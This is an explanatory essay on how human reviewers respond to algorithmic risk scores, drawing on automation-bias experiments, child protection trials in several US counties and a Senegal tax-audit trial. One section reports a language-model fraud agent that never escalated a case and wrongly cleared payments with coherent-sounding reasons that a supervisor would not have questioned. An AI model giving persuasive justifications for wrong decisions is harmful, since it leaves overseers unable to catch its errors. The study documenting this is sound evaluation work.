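Wrong advice from an AI can greatly increase people's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about images that were 60 percent dark. People without advice misclassified 4 percent of these images, and people with it misclassified 35 percent. Telling people beforehand that the system could be wrong reduced this only to 32 percent, but the warning made more difference in the experiment's second phase, when the error rate was 15 percent with it and 24 percent without it.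 On images that were 40 percent dark, where the advice was right, people made errors 13 percent of the time without it and 3 to 5 percent of the time with it.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found the same pattern in identity checks, a task closer to an investigator's. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a program that was right about 93 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than they did with no advice. As a group they did not outperform the program, though in the first experiment between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants did, depending on what the researchers had told them about the program's accuracy. If an agency could identify such people, it might do well to give them the hardest cases.

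Other experiments have found little or no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, then recent, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

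Experiments that compare advice from algorithms with advice from human experts measure only the extra trust that people place in machines. Somebody who trusts every adviser too much would show no automation bias on this test, but would still confirm incorrect flags. People can also trust advice too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

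Studies disagree partly because they test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts looking for crimes by the same offender often checked the AI's suggestions against their own traditional analysis. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, points to gains from combining workers with an algorithm.

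Laboratory tests therefore probably overstate how readily a trained investigator with time and a full file follows a bad flag. They also can't show how being held responsible affects her decisions. A judge in the deception study lost 25 pence for a wrong answer. An investigator who wrongly drops a flag may have to explain herself to an inquiry, but if she follows it, she can say that she followed procedure.

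The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An agency creates the same incentive if it requires a written justification for overriding a score but not for confirming it.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had participants search breast scans first and then showed them the computer's marks. These participants missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. This order is harder to arrange in a scored queue, because investigators already know that any case there scored high. Including random control cases would help if the agency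 hid which cases they were, because investigators could then no longer assume that every case had been flagged.

### How the mix of cases changes the reviewer

Reviewers also respond to how often the cases they see turn out to be bad. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, for example for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between people searching for something present about half the time and people searching for something rare. When the target was rare, people leaned strongly towards answering that nothing was there, but their ability to tell cases with a target from cases without one did not reliably change. In some experiments the share of targets they missed rose from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Small studies tended to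 report the largest effects, which suggests that the published average is too high.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than when they saw the same scans in a session where half had cancer.

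The invented agency's medium tier, with 5 percent fraud, is a queue of this kind. Suppose the rarity of fraud there makes the agency's careful reviewer demand stronger evidence, so that she confirms 65 percent of the frauds instead of 85. In the standard model of such decisions, the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, one for honest claims and one for fraudulent ones, and the reviewer chooses how strong the evidence must be to confirm fraud. If her ability to tell honest claims from fraudulent ones stays the same, she wrongly confirms about 1.1 percent of honest claims instead of 5.

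| Medium tier | Frauds confirmed | Frauds missed | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 765 | 135 | 855 |
| After the shift | 585 | 315 | about 185 |

This reviewer misses 180 more frauds but accuses about 670 fewer honest people, which is arguably an improvement. When most cases in the queue are false positives, a tendency to find nothing partly protects innocent people. A radiologist who misses more cancers, by contrast, has made things worse.

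When most flagged cases are true positives, people tend to answer "yes", which puts the honest minority at greater risk of a wrong decision. A second reviewer may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers doesn't cancel the errors. Investigators used to flags that are right nine times in ten may need a colleague from a different queue to catch the wrong ones.

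Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each case whether they had been right, because the feedback they got most often was that they were right to find nothing. They describe other experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and, as one category became rarer, widened their idea of what belonged in it. A fraud inspector who never learns the outcome of appeals might similarly start to treat careless paperwork as fraud, though visual search experiments have not reliably produced this widening.

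Planting known positives in the queue makes reviewers look harder, but it also makes them raise more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that people in a simulation of breast screening found more targets when the researchers added fake ones, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent. At that rate, the medium tier would produce 3,420 false accusations. Random control cases have the opposite effect, because nearly all of them are honest. If the invented agency replaces 500 of its 2,000 high-tier cases with random ones, the share of fraud in the queue falls from 30 to 23 percent, which is probably too small a change to affect reviewers much.

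### A language model as first investigator

Banks and software firms now propose having an AI agent, a language model that can call up records and write a verdict, review flagged cases first. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested one on 60 simulated mobile money payments that a classifier had scored between 20 and 80 percent, half of them fraudulent. The agent could retrieve the transaction details, the score and the factors behind it, the other accounts involved, and the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and give its reasons.

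The agent was right in 39 cases, or 65 percent. Calling every payment with a score of at least 50 percent fraud gave the right answer in 43, or 71.7 percent. The agent and this rule disagreed on eight cases, and the agent was wrong on six of them. The difference could easily be luck, since eight coin tosses split six to two or more unevenly about 29 percent of the time. The test is fair evidence that this agent didn't improve accuracy, but weak evidence that it reduced it. Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, and ran it only once, so we can't conclude much about newer models.

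In all eight disagreements, the classifier leaned towards fraud and the agent cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. In one case, somebody withdrew 411,566.70 from an account and sent it to a recipient who had received money from nine different senders. The classifier estimated a 67.7 percent chance of fraud. The agent called this score the strongest evidence but wrongly cleared the payment anyway. Its written reasons were coherent every time, so a supervisor who read only those would have had little cause to object.

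The agent never chose to escalate a case. After seeing the results, Sharma wrote a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a classifier score of at most 35 or at least 65 percent. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent had been wrong in both. But Sharma fitted the rule to the same 60 payments, and it missed the agent's other 19 errors.

The agent could retrieve information only from the classifier or the data behind it. HMRC's temporary staff were in much the same position when they suspended child benefit without the payroll check. A better model might make better use of the same records, but it would still need a way to get confirmation from the customer that she had made the payment.

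## Randomised trials with real cases

A few agencies have let researchers test scores on live cases, with staff who had the whole file, could talk to colleagues and were responsible for the result. In a randomised trial, a computer randomly chooses which cases come with a score. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes either from the score or from chance. Researchers use a p-value to judge how easily chance could explain the difference. A p-value of 0.05 means that if the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large one time in 20.

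Random assignment also avoids the selective labels problem, provided the researchers can measure what happened in every case, including those nobody investigated. An agency's own records rarely allow this, but in child protection hospital records do, because a child with a broken arm usually goes to hospital whether or not a social worker has visited.

### A score for child protection teams in Colorado

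The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the most informative of these trials in a large Colorado county. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a Pennsylvania agency that uses a similar score, identifies the county as Larimer. Their latest results are in the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*.

People who suspect that a child is in danger call a hotline. Three-quarters of the calls come from people such as teachers, police officers and doctors, who are legally required to report their suspicions. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers go through the new reports. Someone reads out the allegation, others look up the family's history, and the team agrees on whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30 percent of reports. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

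The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by how likely the county is to place them in foster care within two years. The chance is below half a percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 past cases from 2010 to 2014. It uses several hundred facts, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. It doesn't use the new allegation, a point the teams' training stressed with examples. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. A child with a long history and a high score should get no visit if the new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

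Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The computer assigned whole households to one of two groups, and a household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. For one group, the team saw a score for each child, with the highest displayed most prominently, but no explanation of the scores. For the other group, the team saw no scores. Teams could ignore the tool, but they wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had one. The investigators who later visited families did not see the scores.

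Grimon and Mills then obtained hospital records for the whole state. They started counting visits 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a child being taken to a doctor.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Any injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
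| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

Every row shows a fall, but none is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The 21 percent fall in injuries is about 3.4 fewer admissions per 100 children, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 42 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported this fall as 29 percent.

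Grimon and Mills combined the six kinds of visit into one index of harm, which gives rare and common kinds equal weight. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and children it did not. The largest change was among the children who fared worst. About 0.6 percent of children in the group with scores ended up in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with 1.5 percent in the group without scores (p = 0.004).

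The reliability of these figures depends partly on when the researchers chose them. Economists record their plans in the AEA RCT Registry so that they can't pick the most favourable outcome afterwards. Grimon and Mills listed hospital injuries in 2020 and specified the other kinds of visit in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived. They did not plan the combined index or the comparison of the worst hundredth. They tried other ways of combining the visits, and all gave results in the same direction, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. The score probably reduced harm, but the 21 percent estimate is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

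The system was temporarily down when the team tried to look up scores for 11 percent of the children who should have had one. These children did about as well as those in the group without scores, which supports this reading. Another weakness of the trial is that the teams knew which families came without a score and could have given them less attention. Grimon and Mills found no sign that children without scores did worse on days when the team had many scored cases, but their estimates were imprecise.

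### How the teams used the score

When teams could not see the model's scores, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate. Showing them the scores hardly changed that pattern, and the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

An earlier draft reported that teams who saw the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills later traced this result to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool, and they have since removed those children from the sample.

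Teams have good reasons not to investigate on a high score alone. The county had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score within the previous year, so another visit might add little. Whether a visit is lawful or required also depends more on the new allegation than on the family's history.

Suppose two children both score 18, and a team can investigate only one. The first has an open case and a social worker who visits every fortnight, and the caller is repeating a complaint from last month. The second child's score comes from events four years ago, but the caller mentions a new boyfriend and a bruise. The team might initially choose the first child, then see that both families have a serious history, look harder at what has changed, and choose the second. The investigation rate among children who score 18 is the same either way, but the second choice reaches the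 child who needs the visit more.

The trial's main evidence for a shift of this kind comes from the children whom the teams chose not to investigate. The two groups started out alike, and none of these children got a visit after the first report, so if they came to less harm in one group, that group's teams were better at recognising who was safe. The index of harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower for the uninvestigated children in the group with scores, though the p-value is only a little below 0.1.

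The investigators' own findings are consistent with this. They found an existing injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with about 6 percent in the group without. Among the quarter of children with the highest scores, teams that saw the score were more likely to choose those who had been in hospital in the previous six months, although the teams could not see medical records.

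Sending investigators to children in greater danger can reduce harm overall only if the investigations protect children. Grimon and Mills infer that they do, because harm recorded by hospitals fell across the whole group, not only among the children whose cases the teams did not investigate.

The teams' notes give some idea of how the score changed their thinking. When they could see a score, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm came from the harder cases, the roughly half in which the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

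Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long and messy record, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation in light of it. But they concede that any number on the screen might have had the same effect, by reminding people to consider the family's history. The registered plan included a group of cases with an explanation of the score, which might have helped to settle this, but the agency asked them to drop it. If the score was only a reminder, a paper checklist might achieve some of the same benefit for less money, though the tool cost only about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Grimon and Mills compare this with savings of $1.25 million, assuming the score spared 20 children from maltreatment. The 20 is their estimate for the worst hundredth, which they had not planned to measure, and some of those children had probably already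 suffered maltreatment.

The effects on racial disparities are harder to judge. Among children with scores in the lower half, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. A gap of that size is hard to explain by differences in the allegations, but the trial had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score halved the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but they now report that these reductions are not distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft called the reductions highly significant because of an error in how Grimon and Mills used a statistics program.

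### What the score would have done alone

The agency could not legally test a third group in which decisions followed the score alone, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead took the children whose cases were decided without scores and estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent with the highest scores. Comparing this rule with the county's actual decisions divides the children into four kinds, and the hospital records give the outcome under the rule only for the two kinds where the decisions match.

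| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Outcome known | Outcome unknown, so assume the child would have done as well without the visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Outcome unknown, so try a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped | Outcome known |

The assumption in the upper right favours the score, because it counts no loss from skipping a child whom the team thought was in danger. Even so, children did better in the real group, where teams had the score and made the decision, unless one visit lowers a child's harm by more than a full standard deviation. That effect would be implausibly large, since a standard deviation is about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children.

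The difference is within the margin of error of these estimates, so the trial does not prove that people with a score do better than a score alone. The abstract of *Better Together?* makes a stronger claim than the estimates support. The trial does show that using this score alone to make the decision would have brought no clear gain. The score would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no obvious benefit to their children.

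Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have followed the score slightly more often, for example by always investigating a child who scored 20. Allegheny County has a milder version of this rule, in which the software sets the decision to "investigate" for most scores from 18 to 20 and a supervisor can change it. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not see scores and about 0.1 above when they did (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams without the tool were therefore missing some children in serious danger, and teams with it were missing far fewer, so a compulsory rule would have added little.

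These findings apply to a score that doesn't use what the caller said on the telephone. A model that also used the allegation would be much harder for the team to outperform. Grimon and Mills see the omission as an advantage, because workers who know they have information the model lacks will know when to overrule it. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found in laboratory experiments. But although the omission helps explain why the teams did well with this tool, it doesn't show that an agency would do worse with a better one.

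### Supervisors in Northampton County

A trial of about the same size in Pennsylvania found that staff did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw a score alongside the usual records for a random share of cases. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children with the highest scores, and changed little for the rest. The county also received fewer later maltreatment reports about children whose scores the supervisors saw. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

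*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, from LehighValleyNews.com, describes how the county was using its tool when officials demonstrated it to a council committee. The staff who first read a report did not see its score. If they decided against an investigation, a supervisor ran the report through the tool and could drop it without reading the file if the score was between 1 and 8. The arrangement in the trial may have been different. A child in the lowest band had about a 1 percent chance of entering foster care within a year, compared with 38 percent for a child in the highest band.

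| | Larimer County | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | A team of about five | A supervisor |
| Decision | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No rise in investigations | More placements and services |
| Later harm | Fewer hospital visits | Fewer new reports |

Part of the difference between the Northampton and Larimer results may not be real. Larimer County placed only about 2 percent of the children in foster care during its trial. Grimon and Mills calculate that they had about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in placements, so they could have missed an increase like Northampton's. The difference in services looks more real, because workers in Larimer seem to have opened fewer prevention cases for high-scoring children, and more for low-scoring ones, when they saw the score.

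The two kinds of staff also used the score in different circumstances. A Larimer team saw it in the middle of a discussion, with the allegation fresh in everybody's mind, and had to reach a unanimous decision. If the supervisors in the trial were reviewing reports that a colleague had already rejected, they could have taken a score of 19 as a sign that the colleague might have made a mistake, and acted on it alone. High scores would also have been less surprising in Larimer, where many of the children already had a social worker.

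The Northampton result also needs careful interpretation because the county's model predicts foster care placement. If a high score makes a placement more likely, the score partly causes the outcome it predicts. An analyst who checks the model a year later will find that many high-scoring children went into care and will conclude that the model is accurate. If the county retrains the model on those cases, it will create the same kind of feedback loop as when a police officer patrols where she has already recorded crimes.

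A fall in new reports is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence that the placements were right. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so reports could fall whether or not the child needed to leave. Hospital records are a better measure because they depend less directly on what the agency did. The two measures can also give different results for the same children. In Larimer, new reports fell by only about 5 percent overall. Reports from the police fell by about 12 percent and reports from schools rose by about 8 percent, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that counts of reports are a noisy guide to how children are doing.

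### A smaller trial in Douglas County

The first trial of such a score in Colorado produced less evidence about children's safety. Douglas County ran it for a year from February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research group that built the tools for both Colorado counties. The model used 460 facts, and the developers trained it on records from the rest of the Denver area. A score below 9 meant less than a 5 percent chance of foster care within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance. Teams of caseworkers reviewed the reports together, much as in Larimer, but Douglas County randomised which teams had the tool on a given day.

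The effects were small. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the researchers estimated that teams with the tool spent about 5 percent less time on each report, which would be 45 seconds of a 15-minute discussion. The rate at which teams opened investigations also changed somewhat. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) call the trial's impact "unexpectedly modest" in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, and transcripts of some meetings suggest that the teams gave many of the scores little weight.

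The trial was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on children. The pandemic disrupted it, and because it randomised by team, the same family could be discussed both with and without the tool. If half of the meetings had the tool, a family that came up twice had a three in four chance of being scored at least once, and a family that came up three times had a seven in eight chance. Many families come up repeatedly, so few soon remained that had never been scored. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by assigning each household permanently to one group. Douglas County's result is therefore weak evidence that scores don't help children, and somewhat better evidence that they don't save much time.

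Planned trials in child protection are still rare, and some researchers have had to rely on unplanned circumstances that work like a lottery. For example, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a software constraint to compare decisions made with and without a score.

### Letting an algorithm choose tax audits in Senegal

In the child protection trials, people made the decisions and some of them were given a score. Senegal's tax administration went further and let an algorithm choose half of its annual audits. Until then, inspectors had always chosen the firms themselves. That lets them use what they know about local businesses, but they can also target firms they dislike or spare firms that bribe them.

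The algorithm was a formula that anyone could follow, and the researchers did not train it on past audits. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) registered the design in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. The formula gave each firm points for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy meant the firm's tax return didn't match what others had reported, for example when its customers reported buying more from it than it declared selling. An anomaly meant the firm looked odd beside others of the same size and trade, for example because its profits were unusually low. The data came from tax returns, customs records and government contracts.

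The inspectors first drew up their own list without seeing the algorithm's. The algorithm then chose the same number of firms by taking those with the highest scores. The registered plan covered 317 full audits, which teams of inspectors carry out, and 798 short ones, which inspectors do alone. Only 16 of the 317 firms due for a full audit were on both lists. The short audits also included 202 firms chosen at random, so that both methods can be compared with random selection.

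Each method picked the firms it rated worst, so the trial compared two lists of firms, not two treatments randomly assigned to similar firms. A tax office needs that comparison to decide which list to work from. The algorithm's short audits were randomly assigned to inspectors, who were supposed to do them in a random order so that they couldn't leave the unwelcome ones until last.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that audits chosen by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors. They also detected 47 percent less evasion and brought in less money relative to their cost. They did not reduce corruption either, although reducing it had been one of the main arguments for taking the choice away from inspectors.

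Another 2025 version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, instead gives 18 percentage points and 89 percent less evasion. The 47 percent figure is the better one to use because it appears in both the World Bank's working paper of September 2025 and the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), for which World Bank analysts reran the code and got the same results. Their check confirms the arithmetic, but not that 47 percent is the best summary of the data. The registered plan listed several measures of evasion, including raw sums, logarithms and shares of turnover. When many audits find nothing, switching between such measures can change the percentage a lot, which may be why the same trial produced both numbers. By either figure, the inspectors did much better.

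Audits that never took place may account for some of the shortfall. Suppose, to invent a figure, that inspectors carried out 80 percent of the audits on their own list and 63 percent of those on the algorithm's. If every completed audit had found the same amount, the algorithm's list would have uncovered 21 percent less evasion in total. If the 47 percent covers all listed audits, including those never done, then in this example the completed audits on the algorithm's list must also have found about a third less on average.

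Inspectors may have done badly with the algorithm's firms because the algorithm picked the wrong ones, or because the inspectors worked less hard on firms they hadn't chosen. The second explanation is plausible, since inspectors receive bonuses linked to audits and would understandably prefer the cases they believed in. They might also have done badly because they didn't know why those firms were on the list, as the Dutch childcare officials didn't know why an application had scored high.

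The test of the risk indicators was meant to deal with this last possibility. For each short audit, whichever method had chosen the firm, the researchers randomly gave the inspector one of three things:

- no extra information,
- the three warning signs that had counted most in the firm's score, or
- the three warning signs together with a spreadsheet of the firm's tax returns and of what others had reported about it over four years.

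If inspectors found much more evasion when they had the warning signs, part of the algorithm's problem would be that it gave no reasons for its choices, and the remedy would be to show them. If the information made no difference, the firms themselves would be a more likely cause. The researchers gave the same information about some of the firms that inspectors had chosen, so they could also learn whether a score is useful to someone who has already decided whom to audit. They could not make this comparison for full audits, because inspectors always received the three warning signs for any firm the algorithm had chosen.

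Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. The overlap between the lists supports the role of expertise, since the inspectors looked for different things from the formula and found more. An inspector may know that a shop is always full, or that an owner has just built a large house, and neither fact is in a customs record. A formula that compares a firm's tax return with other people's records is of little use for a firm that sells for cash and imports nothing, because nobody else has reported on it.

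Bachas and colleagues also considered whether the formula was too simple. They estimated that a machine-learning model would have increased the evasion detected only moderately, which suggests that the main limit was the information in the records rather than how the formula combined it. This conclusion should not be extended to the IRS, which has detailed returns for nearly everybody and a long run of random audits to train on. Such records give a model far more information about a taxpayer than an inspector could get by walking past the shop.

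Effort could still explain the result. An inspector who finds more on his own list may know which firms cheat, or may only try harder when auditing them, and the total would look the same. The distinction matters less to a tax office planning next year's audits than to a scientist, because the same inspectors would have to carry out whatever audits the algorithm chose. It still affects the choice of remedy, because better data would help if the algorithm's list was bad but not if the inspectors didn't want to follow it.

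### How judges compare

American judges also receive scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that they have so far had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on whether the overrides make decisions better or worse.

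Little of this evidence comes from randomised trials. Grimon and Mills point out that one trial, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, covered a single judge. It can show how that judge used a score but not how others would. Several other studies compare defendants just above and just below a cut-off. This method is sound, but its results apply only to defendants near the cut-off.

Several differences could explain why a score helps judges less than it helped the Larimer teams. A judge decides alone and may want to punish or deter, and the score gives no information about either aim. Judges also gain less from a summary, because the tools they use draw mainly on simple facts like age, criminal record and pending charges, which a judge can read in a minute. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors. The Larimer score condensed several hundred facts about everybody in a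 household, scattered through years of records, for people who had a few minutes to decide.

The scores for judges may also be somewhat less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome higher than a random person who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.76 for the Larimer score, while one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found 0.64 to 0.73 for bail tools. The comparison is only rough because the outcomes are different.

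Some of the research on judges may also have measured the wrong outcome. Most of it asks whether judges released or jailed more people after they began to see scores. In Larimer County, the score did not increase the number of families that teams investigated, and a researcher who looked only at that number would have concluded that the score had no effect. The improvement appeared only in the hospital records, because the teams made the same number of visits but to different children. The same check is harder to make for judges, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have committed a crime outside it.

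## Natural experiments in child protection and policing

Larimer County let Grimon and Mills choose at random which families got a score, but not every agency will agree to a randomized trial. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decided against one "primarily for practical reasons", according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, in which an accident or a rule change gives scores to some cases and withholds them from others. This can stand in for random assignment if the event had nothing to do with the cases themselves.

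Suppose a computer fault hides the scores from staff every Tuesday. Reports that arrive on Tuesday are probably much like those that arrive on Wednesday, so if staff treat them differently, the scores are probably the reason. The comparison would be misleading if the Tuesday staff were stricter, or if schools called more often on Tuesdays.

Older records can correct for a steady difference of this kind. Suppose staff investigated 40 percent of Tuesday reports and 45 percent of Wednesday reports before there were any scores, and 40 and 42 percent afterwards. The gap shrank from 5 points to 2, so the estimated effect of the score is a 3-point fall in the investigation rate. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the gap would have stayed at 5 points without scores, which nobody can check directly.

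### Scores in the morning only

Haim and Vaithianathan found a real case much like the Tuesday example in a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, the county's case management system could show a score to teams that met in the morning but not to teams that met in the afternoon. Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. For each report, the team could take no action, order an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation, which ends in an official finding on the allegation. As in Larimer County, the score ran from 1 to 20, predicted foster care within two years and did not use the new allegation.

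Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that teams with access to the score took up fewer low-risk reports and more often chose the informal assessment. They found no such effect on high-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though staff consulted the score more often over time. Perhaps staff had already learned what they could from the score, or had learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate, since its developers had trained it on records from 2010 to 2014.

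The evidence for these effects is weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan's main estimates use 6,845 observations and compare mornings with afternoons only after the scores arrived. Their abstract describes a difference-in-differences design with about 130,000 observations, one for each child in each report. But they concede in their discussion of limitations that a difference-in-differences estimate was impossible, because the county's time stamps were too unreliable to separate morning reports from afternoon ones in the period before the scores.

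Among 12,243 observations from after the rollout, morning teams took up 48 percent of their reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. The headline result doesn't explain this difference, which should run the other way if seeing the score made teams take up fewer reports. Haim and Vaithianathan adjust for the supervisor, the date, the type of allegation and other factors, but their main table measures the effect of using the score, and supervisors could choose whether to look at it. A supervisor may well have looked more often when a report was puzzling.

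The study's other estimates don't quite match its main ones. A separate analysis of about 22,800 observations, based on whether the score was available, implies that the score led teams to take up about 5 percentage points more of the reports in the second-highest of five risk categories. The study therefore supports a small effect that probably did not last, but it is poor evidence about which families the score affected.

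Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the categories themselves influenced the teams. The software coloured each score, from green for very low risk to red for very high, and the county had deliberately attached no recommended action to any colour. Two reports just either side of a boundary are almost equally risky, so a sudden jump in the teams' decisions there must come from the label. Teams took up more reports, and ordered more formal investigations, just above the boundary between orange and red. There was mostly no jump at the other three boundaries, except that teams took up fewer reports just above the line between very low and low, which makes little sense. Some of these jumps could be due to chance, because the study examined four boundaries and more than one kind of decision.

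Because the effects were small and faded over time, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider a firmer rule, under which a team investigates every report in the top categories unless it gives reasons not to. Allegheny County already had a rule much like this.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first score of this kind in child protection. The score is still in use, according to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The score matters for the other four-fifths of reports, which mostly allege neglect. A call screener reads the report, can look up the family's records, sees the score and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The investigator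 who visits the family never sees the score, so it can influence the investigator's findings only by causing the visit.

The first version of the tool used two models, one predicting foster care and the other a further report about the child, and displayed the higher of the two results. For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a database fault sometimes gave the models a zero in place of a fact about the family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or very close, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a test they could not have arranged, because showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

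The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff had a real choice. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

| What the screener saw | Accuracy of the score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
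| Score of 11 to 15 | Right or too high | Around 30% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | All such reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low, and investigated reports with such scores about twice as often as others with the same displayed score. The software labeled reports with the highest foster care scores "mandatory". When a report should have had this label, staff investigated it about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

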